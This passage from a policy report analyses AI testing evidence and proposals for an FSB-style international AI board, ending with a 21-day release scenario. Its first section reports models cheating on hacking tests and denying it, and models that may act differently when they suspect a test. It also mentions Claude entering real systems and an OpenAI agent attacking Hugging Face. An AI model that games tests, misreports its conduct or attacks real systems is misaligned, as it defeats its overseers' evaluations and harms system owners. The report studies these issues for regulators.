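In the top row, a pass lowers the panel's estimate of the risk from 10% to about 3%. In the bottom row, a pass barely changes the estimate, but that row is a worst case because it assumes that a dangerous model always changes its behaviour when it suspects a test. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for Mythos 5.2.

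Tests of ability are less affected by a model knowing it is being tested. A model can hide a skill but can't fake one it lacks, so a successful attack is still good evidence. Testers do have to check how the model succeeded, because it may have cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute examined five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked.

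Bad behaviour in a test can also mislead, because a model that attacks a hospital network it takes for a simulation might not attack a real one. A company will probably make this argument if the panel sends an alert based on such a test. The panel can reply that models can mistake a real system for a simulation. In Anthropic's four incidents, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the systems it entered were real.

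A bad test result can therefore still give the panel reason to suspect a danger, but passing a test is a poor reason for the AI Office to close an alert. Records of how a model behaves in ordinary use are better evidence, since ordinary use gives fewer signs that the model is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology wants regulators to rely more on this kind of monitoring after release. But the companies hold those records, and the panel can see them only through the slow procedure described above.

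### What public evidence could settle about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Most outsiders therefore had to judge the model's abilities without using it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review by Ho for the research group Epoch AI, collected the public evidence.

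Ho found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. In April, the model reached a level that the trend had predicted for roughly November. It was much less clear how much better the model was in practice than earlier ones at finding flaws.

A model's attack on a known flaw either works or fails, and testers can compare several models on the same flaws. A long list of newly found flaws is harder to interpret, because readers would need to know how much computation the search took, how many reports were mistaken, how many of the flaws an attacker could use, and what an older model or a skilled person would have found for the same money. Much of that information is in the company's files.

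A panel member writing an alert in June 2026 could have used public sources to make a strong case that the model could exploit flaws. To make a strong case that it could find them, the member would have needed Anthropic's records, and getting those would have required a rapporteur, 20 supporters and the AI Office's consent. The member could have sent the alert without the records, because one well-supported danger is enough for a "reason to suspect". But the alert would have had to treat the two abilities separately, since a company could use the weaker claim to cast doubt on the stronger one.

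## Proposals for an international AI board and the limits of the comparison with finance

In April 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) began asking its members what they knew about Claude Mythos, which most outsiders could then judge only from public evidence. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the FSB wanted to share the answers among its network of regulators and central bankers. Tiff Macklem, Governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, said officials had "work to do" in comparing this danger with others, such as private credit.

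The FSB could do this because it could ask its existing members, which supervise banks. The nearest equivalent for AI is a network of testing institutes that nine governments and the EU launched in 2024. It mainly shares testing methods, and most of its members have no legal power over developers. Several politicians, researchers and company heads have proposed a stronger body.

### Boards on paper

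Proposals to copy the FSB predate the alarm about Mythos. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. Supported by national regulators and international standard-setters, the board would pool their expertise to prevent or respond to AI crises. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, so they could not avoid strict rules by choosing where to base themselves.

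Bremmer and Suleyman would let their board take down an extremely dangerous model after its publication, or direct national authorities to do so, a power the FSB has never had. They don't explain who would judge the model or by what majority, and they want states to keep a final veto over policy decisions. A government proud of its leading developer might well use that veto to block action against the developer's model, even if the model was extremely dangerous.

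Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. They modelled it partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Participating countries would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries and might stop selling those countries specialised chips, so a government that supervised its developers badly would lose trade.

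Canada took up the FSB comparison in September 2026. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, thought a similar global "technology stability" body would make sense. According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), AI minister Evan Solomon raised a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts on 22 September and said it would evaluate models before their release. Canada does not appear to have specified who would sit on the board, what it could order or which findings would require action.

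A board that evaluated AI models would be quite unlike the FSB, which leaves national supervisors to examine individual banks. It would need its own testers, secure computers and access to unreleased models, so it would resemble a medicines agency more than a committee of finance officials.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a US-led AI standards body modelled on another financial body, FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers. Under his proposal, it would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). FINRA has real force because US law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to join, so expulsion ends a broker's business, a threat that a voluntary AI body would lack.

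The heads of the leading American developers broadly agree on independent testing and on a US-led body. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares plans by Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and finds that they differ on Washington's role. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis and Amodei had already proposed a US-led alliance on AI rules at a closed G7 lunch in June, and that Canada agreed but nothing binding followed.

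The proposal closest to a trigger body came from leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. They asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Crossing a threshold would trigger only a meeting of states.

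| Proposal | Members | Powers | Trigger | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board (2023) | National regulators and standard-setters, in direct contact with companies | Coordinate crisis responses; take down dangerous open models | An AI crisis, or publication of an extremely dangerous model | An essay; no government has created it |
| International AI Organization (2023) | States | Certify countries' supervision | A country fails certification and loses trade | Academic proposal |
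| AI Standards Body (July 2026) | US-led | Vet models before release; slow the industry | Presumably a bad test result | Other lab heads want something similar |
| Technology Stability Board (September 2026) | Not specified | Evaluate models before release | Not specified | Canada, and some European campaigners |
| Body in the 21-country statement (September 2026) | UN members | Set standards; verify compliance; convene states | Capabilities cross agreed thresholds | 21 countries and the European Commission |

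### Who supports a board

None of these bodies exists yet. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the 21-country statement, and the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Britain may not be opposed, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

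In November, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories agreed to outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines.

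Carney also sought support from China. After he met President Xi Jinping on 17 November, the Canadian government announced that the two had agreed to strengthen cooperation, but it named no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Carney had reportedly proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. The next day he called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

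In their open letter to EU leaders that month, civil-society groups asked them to back Canada's board, Uuk reports. The EU was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hoped that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would help. On 3 December, Solomon was still telling reporters that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

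### The UN panel reports but triggers nothing

The UN already has an expert body on AI, which governments accepted partly because it has so little power. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel and a global forum, according to PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025). The panel assesses existing research and presents a yearly report to the forum, where governments discuss it. The resolution asks for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it.

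Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a scientific body of this kind, modeled on the UN's climate panel, as well as their stability board. Such a body can give countries without their own laboratories a common account of the facts, which is useful before a negotiation. But nobody is required to respond to its findings. When the UN's AI panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack, no regulator had to decide on a response within two weeks, and no government had to act or explain why it had not.

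### How the FSB gets results without binding law

The FSB also lacks legal force, but the people who agree on its policies work for agencies that have it. Its members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and it reaches about 70 more through six regional groups (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Members typically agree on a policy first, then a specialist body such as the Basel Committee works out the details. National regulators turn these into rules for their own banks, and other members later check whether the regulators have done so.

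The check is usually a peer review, in which officials from several countries examine how others have implemented a policy and publish what they find. In October 2026 the FSB sent the G20 a review of public backstop funding, the temporary government support that a failed bank may need while the authorities wind it up. The review identified gaps in what countries had put in place, which may embarrass finance ministers in front of their G20 counterparts. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists the review with the FSB's other reports.

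The FSB exerts a different kind of pressure by publishing lists. When BNP Paribas moved up a bucket on the list of systemically important banks, the FSB did not have to impose the surcharge, because the banks' own supervisors apply it. In 2011 the FSB also publicly named Libya and Venezuela as jurisdictions it considered uncooperative on international supervisory standards.

International bank rules take effect slowly, and large countries can delay them without being sued. The Basel Committee agreed its last big package of bank capital rules in 2017, and banks were supposed to start following it in 2022. The EU began applying most of it in 2025, Britain postponed its version to 2027, and American regulators proposed theirs in 2023 but had not finalized it two years later.

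Governments could easily copy some of this for AI. Those with testing institutes could review one another's methods next year, without a treaty, and publish the results. Regulators could also share incident reports, as the 21 countries want.

The national regulators that apply international standards in finance are harder to replicate for AI than the international board itself. The EU has the AI Office, and China makes companies register public chatbots with its internet regulator before launch. The United States has no federal licence for AI developers, so an American official could agree to a standard on an international board but have no authority to apply it. Banking rules also use a common measure, capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, and there is no equally precise measure of the danger from AI.

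A list of dangerous models might even backfire. Banks dislike being placed in a higher bucket because they must then hold more capital. If an international board named the five models most capable of hacking and attached no obligations, the developers could advertise the result.

### Closing a bank and stopping a model

Financial authorities can act overnight because a bank cannot lawfully operate without a licence. They can also limit the damage afterwards by guaranteeing deposits, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank, or by buying bonds, as they did in the gilt crisis. No public authority has a comparable tool for undoing harm from an AI model.

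Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, seems to have noticed the gap. In September he called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A switch would help with a model that runs only on its developer's computers, if the developer used it in time, but not with a model whose weights (the trained numbers that make it work) were already on other people's machines.

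Bremmer and Suleyman give two examples of how quickly copies spread. Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in 2023. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, volunteers and small companies had built freely available models that matched its performance at less than one-sixtieth of its size. The take-down power in their proposal would therefore work best in the first hours after publication, since removing the download page later would leave existing copies in circulation.

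Release is also a less reliable checkpoint for AI than it looks, because models can cause harm before then. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so a board that evaluated models shortly before release could have been too late. Companies also use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them to customers. Banks can do less in private, because a loan or a derivative needs a counterparty, which often has a supervisor too.

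Finance and AI also differ in which governments have something to lose. The 29 banks on the FSB's list have their headquarters in ten countries. Each country has good reason to worry about banks based in the other nine, so all ten gain something by submitting to common rules. The strongest AI developers, however, are almost all American or Chinese. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a contest with one winner and fear each other's lead more than the technology's dangers. Even if the other 22 FSB jurisdictions agreed on every detail of an AI board, they would have few leading developers for it to oversee.

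They would still have some power as customers. The EU can restrict models on its market, and if Canada, Japan, Britain and others made the same tests a condition of sale, a developer would have to take them or lose a lot of revenue. This is roughly how Trager and colleagues expected their certificates to work. This power is less useful against a model that a company keeps for itself or gives away.

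### What defenders of the comparison can answer

Finance has faced new products too. When mortgage securities spread in the early 2000s, supervisors had no record of how they would behave in a national fall in house prices. The supervisors' performance in that case is a poor argument for copying their methods. The FSB's current work on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, is more encouraging but slow. It issued recommendations in 2023, and in October 2026 it was still working out how to help authorities implement them and monitor the risks across borders.

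An AI board would have far fewer companies to watch than financial regulators do. The Basel Committee collects figures from more than 75 banks every year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. A board could place a few examiners in each and learn more about frontier AI than any government knows today. It would also need only a few governments to cooperate, and in principle just one for those three companies.

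The same concentration makes the companies hard to supervise. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, but the ratio of about 33 to 1 suggests that much of the expertise is in private companies. The small number of companies to supervise may also grow, because cheaper training and distillation let others catch up with the previous year's most advanced models.

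The lack of a past catastrophe may be the biggest political obstacle. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The FSB's history supports this, since the G20 launched it about seven months after Lehman Brothers failed. But G20 leaders built it from the weaker Financial Stability Forum, which was created after the Asian financial crisis. A weak AI board could likewise be worth having, even if it achieved little at first, because governments could strengthen it when a crisis came.

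The FSB can do a few things about AI. In August 2026 Bailey asked G20 governments to support the safe release and deployment of advanced models, and in October the FSB published sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Its members can require banks to prepare for attacks and can question their choice of suppliers, but they can't tell a developer to delay a model.

### Three weeks before release

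To see how the existing procedures would cope with a deadline, suppose a company tests a new model on a simulated bank network on day 0 and plans to release it on day 21. The model takes over the whole network in four of ten attempts, which no earlier model has managed.

The example also assumes, generously, that the company tells the experts the same day, and that European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) and Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) procedures apply to AI models. The time for drafting and calling meetings is a guess, while the other periods come from the rules or past cases.

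An ESRB-style board could probably be the first body to act publicly. If staff wrote an analysis by day 5, the chair could call an extraordinary meeting for day 8 instead of waiting for the next ordinary one, which might be three months away. The board could adopt a confidential warning at that meeting and send it to the AI regulator the same day. The ESRB's two general warnings took 7 and 12 days to be published, and at that pace the public would learn of the danger between day 15 and day 20. The regulator could agree with the warning and still take no action.

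An FSOC-style designation would be far too slow under the ordinary procedure, since the first notice period alone lasts 60 days and MetLife's whole case took about 520 days. Under the emergency procedure, members could vote on day 3, and the company would be notified by day 4 and have until day 14 to request a hearing.

That decision would be binding and would come with 17 days to spare, but it would only put the company under supervision. A designation does not forbid the company to launch a product on day 21. To prevent that, regulators would need to have written a rule in advance, such as a ban on releasing a designated model until an outside evaluation is complete. The chair could also block the vote, a real possibility if the government wants its national champion to stay ahead.

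The EU's scientific panel needs 31 votes. If members finish a draft on day 5 and vote by day 9, the AI Office has up to two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. That puts the deadline on day 23, two days after the release. If the office asks a question on day 19 and the drafter answers on day 26, the deadline moves to day 40. The process could also be faster, and members might vote on day 4 and the AI Office might decide on day 5.

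Even then, the AI Office would only be deciding to investigate. If it first sent the company questions on day 5 and the company took four weeks to reply, the answers would arrive on day 33. An evaluation would still have to follow before the Commission could request measures to reduce the risk. Before day 21, the company could also argue that the Act does not cover a model still in testing, and the Commission official who spoke to Euronews would partly agree.

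| | ESRB-style warning | FSOC-style designation | EU qualified alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast version | Confidential warning on day 8, public from day 15 | Emergency vote on day 3 | Decision to investigate on day 5 |
| Slower version | Wait of up to three months for a meeting | About day 520 | Decision on day 23, or day 40 after one question |
| Where it can stall | Calling a meeting; the vote to publish; the regulator's response | The chair's vote; a lack of rules to apply; a lawsuit | 31 votes; an incomplete alert; the exemption for testing; the evaluation |
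| Legal bar to release on day 21 | None | None, without a rule written in advance | None |

The company would therefore still be free to release the model on day 21 under all three procedures. It might choose to wait, because a confidential warning on day 8 would give its safety staff a strong argument for delay, and a public one would worry its customers and insurers.

The harm from a late decision depends on how the company releases the model. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the Commission could restrict it on day 60 and still prevent most of the later attacks. If the company publishes the weights on day 21, a decision on day 23 comes too late to keep them from anyone who downloaded them in the first two days.
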